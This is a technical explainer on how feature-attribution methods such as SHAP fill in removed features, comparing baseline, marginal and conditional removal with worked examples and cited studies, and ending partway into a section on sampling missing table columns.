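# Removing features with plausible values: generative infilling and surrogate models in feature attribution

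## What it means to remove a feature from a model

Feature attribution explains what a machine-learning model did with a particular input. Suppose a bank's model takes in an applicant's age, income, employment and a dozen other facts, and returns a probability of 0.9 that the applicant will repay a loan. An attribution method gives each of those facts, called features, a score for its share in the 0.9. Features can also be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the hourly readings of a heart monitor. People use the scores to debug models, satisfy regulators and look for patterns in scientific data.

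Many attribution methods remove a feature from a model and measure how much the output changes. But a trained model is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ with a fixed number of inputs, and most models cannot compute an output when one is missing. Removing income from a loan model therefore means choosing what to put in its place, and different choices can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

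The idea predates the current wave of neural networks. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko scored each feature of an input by how much the prediction changed when they treated its value as unknown. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated the features as players in a cooperative game and used sampling to avoid evaluating exponentially many feature combinations. The best-known method in this line is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

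By 2020 there were dozens of explanation methods with different names and notations, and it was hard to see how they were related. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 of them work by removing features. These include SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input) and occlusion (which blanks out patches of an image). They describe each method as a combination of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarize the results as one score per feature. The choices are independent, so a removal rule invented for one method will usually work in another.

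### Three rules for filling the gap

Let $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ be the full set of features. A coalition $S$ is the subset treated as known, $x_S$ is the values of those features in the input $x$ being explained, and $\bar S$ is the set of remaining features. The value function $v(S)$ is the output assigned to the input when only the features in $S$ are known. When all features are known, there is nothing to fill in, so $v(N)=f(x)$, the model's ordinary output. Removal rules differ in how they define $v(S)$ for every smaller coalition.

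Baseline removal replaces each missing feature with a fixed value $b$, such as zero, a grey pixel or an unknown-word token:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S}).$$

Replacing a feature with a fixed value takes a single run of the model. But an income of zero is a striking fact about a loan applicant, and an ordinary model can't distinguish it from an income nobody recorded. Some models do learn to read a placeholder as "missing", but only because their training data contained such gaps. The scores also depend on which baseline the analyst picks. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model $f=x_1x_2$ at the input (1,1). The two features share the credit equally when the baseline is (0,0), but the second feature gets all of it when the baseline is (1,0).

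Marginal removal replaces the missing features with values drawn from the data, without regard to the features kept, and averages the outputs:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x')}\big[f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

In practice this means picking a random row of the dataset, copying its values for the missing features into the input, running the model, and repeating with other rows. The copied values fit with each other because they come from the same row, but they may not fit with the features that were kept. A cruder variant draws each missing feature separately, so the copied values may not fit with each other either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes unrealistic inputs more of a problem, but the analysts in its user study rated the cruder variant the clearest.

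Conditional removal draws the missing features from their distribution given the ones that are known:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

This rule draws a 19-year-old student's missing income from the incomes of people like that student. It is appealing but hard to apply, because it requires estimating the distribution of those incomes.

Covert and colleagues add that any such rule should satisfy the condition that $v(S)$ does not depend on the actual values of the removed features. Blurring part of an image is a popular way of "removing" it, but it fails this condition. A blurred mountain, for example, still leaves a large mountain-shaped smear that the model can use.

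### A worked example

Suppose a model $f$ has two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that usually agree. The combinations (1,1) and (0,0) each make up 40% of the data, and (1,0) and (0,1) each make up 10%. The model gives $f(1,1)=0.9$ and $f(0,1)=0.3$. We want to remove $x_1$ from the input (1,1) while keeping $x_2=1$.

Replacing $x_1$ with a baseline of zero changes the input to (0,1), and the output is 0.3. Marginal removal averages the output over the values of $x_1$ in all rows. Half of them have $x_1=1$, so the result is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6$. Conditional removal uses only the rows where $x_2=1$. Of those, $0.4/0.5$, or 80%, have $x_1=1$, so the result is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$.

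The simplest way to turn these numbers into an attribution is leave-one-out, which scores a feature by the change in output when that feature alone is removed:

$$a_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The score for $x_1$ is 0.6 with the zero baseline, 0.3 with marginal removal and 0.12 with conditional removal, although the model, input and data are the same in all three cases. The conditional score is small because $x_1$ is probably 1 when $x_2=1$, so observing $x_1$ adds little information once $x_2$ is known.

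Leave-one-out has a blind spot, and conditional removal makes it worse. If two features are exact copies of each other, removing either one loses no information, so both score zero even when the model relies on nothing else. The Shapley value avoids this by looking at smaller coalitions as well. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in some order, and noting how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

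$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions: the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores, a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their scores. An exact calculation requires $v$ for all $2^n$ coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which one samples orders at random.

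To finish the example, let the model be $f=0.1+0.6x_1+0.2x_2$, which agrees with the two outputs given above and adds $f(1,0)=0.7$ and $f(0,0)=0.1$.

| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (zeros) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

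The model weights $x_1$ three times as heavily as $x_2$. Baseline and marginal removal reproduce that ratio, while conditional removal gives three to two, because part of the credit for $x_1$ passes to the feature that predicts it. Conditional removal can even give credit to a feature the model never uses, which is the main complaint against it. The four conditions behind the Shapley formula determine how to divide a given $v$, but not which $v$ to divide.

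### Inputs that could not exist

The marginal rule combines feature values from different examples, and some combinations make no sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from United States census data. If the rule keeps a person's marital status as "never married" and draws their family relationship from a random row, it may draw "husband". The model will still return a prediction for this combination, and the rule will average that prediction with the rest.

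Researchers usually say that such a splice lies off the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes this more precise. Suppose a smaller number $d$ of hidden factors generates the $n$ features, with little noise. Real examples then satisfy $n-d$ equations relating the features, and a splice will generally break some of them. The paper illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. Combining some pixels from one digit with pixels from other, randomly chosen digits produces an image that doesn't represent any digit. The training data contained nothing like it, so nothing constrains the model's output there.

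Bad splices can change which feature ranks first. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built a small loan dataset in which age determines a second column, life stage. They explained the rejection of a 35-year-old applicant with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model and uses marginal removal by default. Some splices combined the age of 35 with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old. Life stage ranked first, with a score of 0.23. When the researchers required every age to appear with its own life stage, the score for life stage fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. They computed every coalition in full, so sampling noise cannot explain the switch. This is one constructed case, and they caution that the exact zero may not carry over to others. The fix is milder than full conditional removal, since it rules out combinations that break known constraints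 and otherwise draws values as before.

Impossible splices are the extreme case of a more common distortion, in which marginal removal uses combinations that do occur in the data, but too often or too rarely. In the two-feature example, (0,1) makes up one in five rows with $x_2=1$, but marginal removal uses it half the time. The marginal and conditional rules are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, which they rarely are in real datasets.

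Some of the literature favors conditional removal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as having become standard for Shapley-based explanation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, the longer version of their survey, argue that it is the only removal rule consistent with the ordinary axioms of probability. However, according to Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision-tree models, default to marginal removal. Gnasso works on the conditional version but still calls the choice unsettled because the two rules measure different things. Convenience probably plays a part as well, since marginal removal needs only a table of data, whereas conditional removal needs a distribution that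 has to be estimated.

### Two routes to conditional removal

With a few yes-or-no features, one can estimate the conditional distribution from the rows that match the known features, and average the model's output over those rows. Frye and colleagues did this on a survey of drug use with ten binary features. With continuous features or images this fails, because almost no two rows match and each of the $2^n$ coalitions has a different conditional distribution. A learned approximation is then needed, and there are two ways to get one.

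One is to train an infiller, a generative model that supplies values for the removed features. It proposes $K$ completions $\tilde x^{(1)},\dots,\tilde x^{(K)}$ of the missing part, the original model runs on each completed input, and the average estimates the value function:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\,\tilde x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

Averaging over completions matters because a single completion in the two-feature example yields either 0.9 or 0.3, never the correct 0.78. Some image methods still use only one completion, presumably because each one takes a lot of computation. One practical advantage of an infiller is that it depends on the data and not on the model, so the same infiller can be used for every model trained on that data. Another is that its completions are ordinary inputs, so a person can inspect them and catch impossible combinations such as a never-married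 husband.

The other way is to learn $v(S)$ directly, without filling in the missing values. A surrogate model $g(x_S)$ receives the input with some features masked out and is trained to predict the original model's output on the complete input. The visible features don't fully determine that output, so the prediction that minimises squared error is the average output over all inputs with the same visible features, which is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. After training, one run of the surrogate replaces many runs of the infiller and the original model. Unlike an infiller, however, a surrogate must be trained anew for each model, and it produces no completed inputs to inspect if a score looks odd.

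Generative infilling and surrogate models both make the explanation depend on a second learned model, which makes mistakes of its own. The resulting attributions are hard to check because there are no known true attributions to compare them with. Researchers mostly use indirect tests, two of which are especially common.

The deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images, removes an input's features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records how fast the model's output falls. A faster fall counts in favour of the explanation. However, each step also needs a rule for removing the feature, and the output may fall simply because the input has become unrealistic.

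Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing features at random. Because the new model has learned from data with the same gaps, unfamiliar inputs are no longer a likely cause of the drop, but the test requires a full training run for each fraction of features removed.

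## Choosing between describing the model and describing the data

Marginal and conditional removal can give very different scores for the same prediction, and better estimation will not remove the difference, because they describe different things. Marginal removal describes what the model computes from its inputs, while conditional removal describes the information each input provides about the output, given how inputs occur together. The difference is clearest in a model that ignores one of its features.

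### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the model's output for the input (1,1). That output is 1 and the average output is 0, so there is one unit of credit to divide between the features.

For normal features like these, the expected value of $X_1$ given $X_2=x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. Conditional removal therefore gives

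$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=1,\quad v(\{2\})=0.8,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

With two features there are only two orders to average over. If $x_1$ arrives first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ arrives first, it adds 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for $x_1$. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1+0.2)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0+0.8)=0.4.$$

Under marginal removal, knowing $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its overall average, so $v(\{2\})=0$ and the values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional rule gives $x_2$ 40% of the credit, even though changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output.

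For a general correlation $\rho$, the conditional values are $\phi_1=x_1-\rho x_2/2$ and $\phi_2=\rho x_2/2$. At the input (0,1) with $\rho=0.8$, the features score −0.4 and +0.4, even though the model returns exactly its average output. These scores make sense as a record of how someone's forecast changes, since seeing $x_2=1$ raises it and seeing $x_1=0$ brings it back down, but they are wrong as an account of what the model did with $x_2$.

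The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal score was zero. When the researchers included it in the features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit and reduced the other features' share.

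### No credit for a feature the others determine

Conditional removal can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose that in all real data the other features, written $x_{-i}$, determine feature $i$ exactly, so that $x_i=h(x_{-i})$. Once we know $x_{-i}$, only one value of $x_i$ is possible, and conditional removal puts that value straight back:

$$v(N\setminus\{i\})=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}\big]=f\big(x_{-i},h(x_{-i})\big)=f(x)=v(N).$$

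The conditional leave-one-out score $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$ is zero when the other features determine $x_i$, however heavily the model relies on $x_i$. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from body mass index alone, in a dataset that also lists height and weight. Any two of these three numbers determine the third, so all three score zero, and the explanation makes it look as if no feature affected the prediction.

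Features that are merely predictable lose part of their credit. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the conditional leave-one-out score works out to

$$a_i=\beta_i\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid X_{-i}=x_{-i}]\big),$$

which is the coefficient times the distance between the feature and what the other features would lead us to expect. Marginal removal measures the distance from the overall average instead. In the example with two normal features, $x_1$ scores 0.2 under the conditional rule and 1 under the marginal one. Words that the rest of a sentence makes predictable lose credit in the same way.

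Shapley values reduce this effect because they also use smaller coalitions. If the correlation in the example rises to 1, $x_1$ still gets half the credit, but the other half goes to $x_2$, even though the model ignores it.

### The case against conditional removal

Papers in this dispute often call marginal removal "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". "Interventional" comes from causal inference, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. For example, observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of rain, but pushing the needle down does not.

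Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply this distinction to the model itself. They separate an applicant's true characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the program. The characteristics may influence one another in complicated ways, but the program responds only to the numbers, and one can change the income field without touching the others. Setting the known fields to $x_S$ therefore leaves the rest with their usual joint distribution:

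$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $do$ marks an intervention and $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is marginal removal. Using it requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and approximated these with marginal ones, assuming that features are roughly independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectations are the right quantity, and that researchers who try to improve the values by estimating the conditional distribution make them worse.

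They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found that marginal values came closer to the true attributions than conditional values did. These experiments add little, because the "true" attribution they used was $\beta_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which Chen and colleagues note is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments measure how far conditional values differ from marginal ones, but the claim that they should not differ rests on the causal argument.

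In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) adopt a dummy axiom that requires a score of zero for any feature whose value never affects $f$. Shapley's theorem guarantees a zero score only for features that never change $v$, and under conditional removal a feature can change $v$ without ever changing $f$. They fitted a sparse linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten available measurements. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. They warn that in a fairness audit, such scores could convince people that a model depends on a feature its developers deliberately excluded.

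Another of their examples is more troubling because the model does use the feature, but the score has the wrong sign. The model is $f=100x+y$, and the data consist of (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) in equal proportions. When $y$ rises from 0 to 1 with $x$ fixed at 1, the output rises from 100 to 101, but the conditional Shapley value of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only alongside $x=1$, so observing $y=0$ implies a high output. Anyone reading these scores would conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

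A further difficulty is that conditional scores depend on how many columns the analyst lists. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding a redundant copy of one feature changes the credit of all the others. In the example with two normal features, add a copy of $x_2$, which the model also ignores. Now $x_1$ comes first in only a third of the orders, so its score is

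$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times0.2\approx0.47,$$

down from 0.6. The two columns that the model ignores share the remaining 0.53. With nine such columns in total, $x_1$ would get 0.28. Marginal removal gives all these columns zero and leaves $x_1$ at 1.

But Kumar and colleagues do not recommend marginal removal either. They describe a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3=x_1x_2$. If $x_3$ is replaced with a value from another row, it almost always stops being equal to $x_1x_2$. They call the choice a catch-22. They also doubt that Shapley values suit feature attribution outside narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

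### The case for staying on the data manifold

Suppose two features are always equal in real data, and compare the models $f=x_1$ and $f'=x_2$. They make the same prediction for every loan applicant, but marginal removal gives all the credit to $x_1$ for $f$ and to $x_2$ for $f'$. Frye and colleagues argue that models that agree on all real data should get the same explanation. Conditional removal has this property because it evaluates models only on realistic inputs.

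Defenders of marginal removal can reply that $f$ and $f'$ are different programs, and that anyone who entered unequal values could tell them apart. The disagreement is therefore about whether an explanation should cover the model's behavior on inputs that do not occur. Frye and colleagues argue that it should not, because the model is untrained on those inputs and averaging many arbitrary outputs is not a controlled experiment.

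They also show what conditional values converge to when the model is very good. Let $f_y(x)$ be the predicted probability of label $y$, and suppose it equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$. Then

$$v(S)=\int p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})\,dx_{\bar S}=p(y\mid x_S).$$

The formula no longer includes the model, only the probability of the label given the known features, so each feature's attribution depends on how well it predicts the label. This may be exactly what a scientist wants, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that the model is bad, because it assumes that the model is perfect.

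To test the prediction, Frye and colleagues used the drug survey mentioned earlier. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. Then they trained a separate forest for every subset of the ten, 1,024 in all, and computed Shapley values from the gain in accuracy when each feature became available. These values agreed with the conditional values of the original forest, but not with its marginal values. The conditional values therefore reflected how much each drug improves predictions by models trained on the data, without requiring a new model for each subset. A critic could accept this result and cite it as proof that conditional removal describes the data.

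TreeSHAP has a mode that estimates conditional expectations from the training rows in each branch of a tree, and Kumar and colleagues class it as a conditional method. In the comparison on the drug data, however, its scores roughly followed the marginal ones, so the name of a setting in a software package is weak evidence of which quantity it computes.

In a census experiment on bias, Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The networks have the same test accuracy and give the same prediction for 98.5% of the people in the data. The marginal value for sex is substantial in one network and zero in the other, while the conditional values are similar in both. An auditor who relied on marginal values would therefore pass only one of the networks, even though their predictions are nearly identical.

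How well conditional values protect against this is less certain. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a similar census test in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, using two models that agreed on more than 99% of test cases. The conditional value for sex also fell by more than half, though less than the marginal value did. The guarantee assumes exact agreement on the data, and neither pair of models met that condition. Conditional removal is also less reliable where data are sparse. If the known features are unusual, every plausible completion is unusual too, so the average depends on outputs that few examples constrain. Both teams also had to estimate the conditional values, and estimates can fail where the exact values would not.

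Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional explanations on synthetic outliers, where the correct answer is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five are readings of the opposite value. A detector separated the two kinds of point perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Marginal explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers when noise was minimal and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

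This happens because marginal removal often fills the gaps in a point built around 0 with readings from a point built around 1. The result looks like an outlier, so the detector flags it even when none of the five faulty features is present. But this task suits conditional removal unusually well, because an outlier here is by definition a point whose features do not fit together. The gap would probably be smaller in a task where each feature contributes separately to the output.

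Marginal scores can fail in a related way when they are averaged over a whole dataset. With conditional removal, Frye and colleagues interpret these averages as each feature's share of the model's accuracy. They built a small example with disease severity, treatment intensity and death. More severe cases get more treatment and die more often, but at a given severity, treatment slightly reduces deaths. The marginal average for treatment was negative, as if knowing about treatment made the model less accurate. The effect was stronger in a real dataset of abalone, whose lengths and weights are closely related.

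### Two tasks with different winners

Chen and colleagues argue that neither rule is right in general, and they support this with two experiments. One concerns applicants who want to improve their chances of getting a loan. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each rule, then set up to ten of them, in that order, to the dataset average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. Some of the features that rank high under the conditional rule do so because of correlation, and changing them has little effect on the model's output.

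For a model of this type, the result is mathematically almost guaranteed, because the marginal score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is also the change in log odds from setting the feature to its average. The experiment is better read as an illustration of why the marginal rule fits the question.

The other experiment uses a model only to find which genes drive a drug response. The researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated the response as the sum of their activity plus noise, so the true causes were known. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley value, once using conditional values and once using marginal ones. At every position in the list, more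 of the 40 true genes had appeared in the conditional ranking than in the marginal one.

A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. Marginal removal accurately shows which gene the model uses. Conditional removal assigns some of the importance to the dropped genes, including some that are the real causes.

Another way to get this benefit is to change the model. The researchers kept marginal removal but replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated features share weight. This spread the credit across those features. The approach is attractive because the explanation stays faithful to the model and nobody has to estimate a conditional distribution, but it requires the freedom to choose the model, which an outside auditor does not have.

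### Compromises and their costs

Some researchers have tried to keep the causal reading of marginal removal without the impossible inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a method called ManifoldShap. (Two of the three also wrote the causal argument against conditional removal.) Their value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in\mathcal{Z}\big],$$

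where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region that contains the realistic inputs. In the simplest version, one makes splices as in marginal removal, discards those outside $\mathcal{Z}$, and averages the model's output over the rest. A classifier trained to recognize realistic inputs can decide which to discard. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do outside it.

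In a simulated test by Taufiq and colleagues, the output depended on $x_1$ alone, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.85. Conditional removal ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$ for over 30% of inputs, ManifoldShap did so for 4%, and marginal removal for none. They then changed the model outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal removal ranked $x_2$ first for more than half the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

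The 4% illustrates how ManifoldShap weakens the guarantee that an unused feature gets zero credit. The guarantee holds only if the feature doesn't affect which inputs count as realistic, and in correlated data it usually does. When two binary features always match and the model uses only one, ManifoldShap keeps only the spliced inputs in which they match, and it gives the unused feature the same credit as conditional removal does.

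The result also depends on the boundary of $\mathcal{Z}$. In the earlier example with two binary features, when only $x_2=1$ was known, marginal removal gave 0.6 and conditional removal gave 0.78. If $\mathcal{Z}$ includes the two rarer combinations, (1,0) and (0,1), ManifoldShap gives 0.6. If it excludes them, only (1,1) remains and ManifoldShap gives 0.9. No choice of boundary gives 0.78, because the method only excludes splices outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and does not adjust how often the allowed ones occur.

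Yeh and colleagues take a different approach and multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, $p$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S}),$$

where $b$ is a baseline. Unrealistic inputs have low density, so the model's behavior on them hardly counts. They prove that this joint-baseline value function is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms covering both the model and the data, including robustness to changes in low-density regions. In their census test its score for sex fell only slightly. It is also cheaper than conditional removal, since it needs a density estimate for each input but no samples from a conditional distribution.

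But the scores no longer explain $f$. They add up to $f(x)p(x)-f(b)p(b)$, which mixes the size of the prediction with how typical the input is. Even a model that always returns 1 would get nonzero scores, because some features make the input more typical than the baseline. In a worse case from Taufiq and colleagues, the features are independent standard normals and $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets all the credit even though the model ignores it.

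The image results of Yeh and colleagues fit this criticism. In a deletion test on 50 photographs, joint-baseline scores did best when the researchers tracked $f$ times $p$. When they tracked only the model's output, $f$, ordinary baseline removal did better, with an area under the curve of 0.504 against 0.549 (lower is better).

### Which rule suits which purpose

Debugging usually calls for marginal or baseline removal. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a leaked patient number wants to know whether the model uses that column, and a conditional score could be high merely because the number correlates with the hospital. The model's behavior on odd inputs may also matter, since broken sensors and data-entry errors produce such inputs. The main danger is that a score comes mostly from impossible splices. A reasonable check is to repeat the calculation with ManifoldShap or to look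 at the splices with the most extreme outputs.

Recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision, also calls for a rule that is faithful to the model, but recourse is more complicated than the LendingClub experiment suggests. The features in that experiment included age, which applicants cannot change to match the average. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything they cannot change, so that only changeable features can receive credit.

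Changing one feature in the real world can also change others. Finishing a degree changes an applicant's education field and may also raise their income, an effect that marginal removal ignores. Conditional removal accounts for this link but also uses it to infer education from income, so income gets credit for what it reveals about education. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by crediting each causal link between features instead of the features themselves. Their method requires a diagram of which features cause which, and lenders seldom have one they could defend.

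Bias audits need both marginal and conditional removal, because "does the model use sex?" can mean two things. Marginal removal tests whether the model responds to the sex column. Conditional removal tests whether sex carries information about the model's output, including through proxies such as occupation. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional removal can detect this information even when the developers left the sensitive feature out, as with body mass index in the mortality model.

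The census experiment shows that a marginal score of zero does not rule out bias in a model. A conditional score above zero is not proof of bias either, since it may reflect an association that the auditor considers legitimate. Its size also depends on how many proxies are on the list of features. Directly comparing the model's outputs across groups is simpler than using either score and should probably come first.

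Conditional removal is better suited to scientific discovery, provided that the model predicts well. A biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests would rather see every gene in a correlated group than only the one that a Lasso happened to keep. But conditional removal gives credit both to genes that cause the response and to genes that are merely correlated with them, and the biologist can't distinguish the two from the scores. In the leukaemia experiment, the researchers could count the true genes only because they had simulated the response.

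## Sampling plausible values for missing table columns

An infiller for tables keeps the known columns of a row fixed, draws $K$ sets of values for the missing ones, and averages the model's outputs on the completed rows. This is Monte Carlo estimation. The hard part is drawing the values from the right distribution, and samplers differ mainly in how they estimate that distribution.

### Why one best guess is not enough

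A simpler idea is to fill each gap once, with its expected value. To see why this fails, return to the two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8, but let the model be $f=x_1^2$. We know that $x_2=2$ and want to remove $x_1$. Given $x_2=2$, $x_1$ has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$v(\{2\})=\mathbb{E}[X_1^2\mid X_2=2]=1.6^2+0.36=2.92.$$

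Plugging in the mean gives 2.56, which leaves out the variance. Marginal removal ignores $x_2$ altogether and gives 1.

Plugging in the expected value gives the right answer for a linear model, but the error can be large for models with thresholds, such as decision trees. If the model returns 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, plugging in the expected value of 1.6 gives 0, but the correct value is about 0.25, the probability that $x_1$ exceeds 2. A categorical column such as occupation has no mean, and filling in the most common category ignores the others.

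A single random draw is right on average but very noisy. In the example with $x_1^2$, the output varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 2, so the average of $K$ draws has a typical error of $2/\sqrt{K}$, or about 0.13 for 250 draws and 0.06 for 1,000. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021) used 250 draws per coalition in the simulations for *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* and found that more draws helped only slightly. More draws reduce only the noise, so if the sampler has learned the wrong distribution, the average still converges to the wrong answer.

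Noise also turns into bias when a later step squares the estimate. Gnasso measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset using the squared gap between $f(x)$ and $v(S)$. With $K$ draws, the squared gap is too large on average by the variance of the output divided by $K$, or about 0.2 in the example with 20 draws. Gnasso corrects this by splitting the draws into two halves, computing the gap with each half, and multiplying the two gaps. The errors in the two gaps are independent, so they cancel on average.

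The values sampled for the missing columns must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a third feature $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.8 with both of the others, and the model is $f=x_1x_3$. Given $x_2=2$, the two missing features both average 1.6, but they still tend to be high or low together, so the correct average output is 2.72. A sampler that draws them separately gives 2.56.

### A different distribution for every coalition

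The sampler must produce a new set of draws for every coalition. With ten columns there are 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so explaining one row with 250 draws per coalition takes 255,500 model runs. With 30 columns there are more than a billion coalitions.

Sampling coalitions at random avoids most of this work. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) builds on Kernel SHAP, which finds the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the values of $v(S)$. With ten columns, a coalition of one known column has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Drawing coalitions in proportion to their weights concentrates the computation on those that most affect the regression.

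This limits the number of model runs, but the sampler must still handle any coalition it is given. Some samplers need a separate fit for each coalition, while others learn the joint distribution once and can then condition on any set of columns.

### Borrowing values from similar rows

The most direct approach looks for training rows that resemble the explained row in the known columns and copies the missing values from them. Aas and colleagues do this with weights. They compute a distance $D_S$ between the explained row and each training row, using only the known columns and adjusting for their scales and correlations. Each training row then gets the weight

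$$w=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D_S^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and the estimate of $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs on the completed rows. To save time, one can keep only the closest rows that together hold, say, 90% of the total weight.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how similar a row must be to count. In the example with $f=x_1^2$ and $x_2=2$, a bandwidth of 0.1 gives 2.88 with unlimited data, close to the correct 2.92. But in a table of 2,000 rows, the total weight is equivalent to only about 27 rows, so the estimate is noisy. A bandwidth of 0.5 raises the total to about 180 rows but lowers the answer to 2.13. Most neighbours of an extreme value are less extreme, so a wide bandwidth pulls the estimate towards the centre of the data. With a very large bandwidth, all rows count equally and the method becomes marginal removal.

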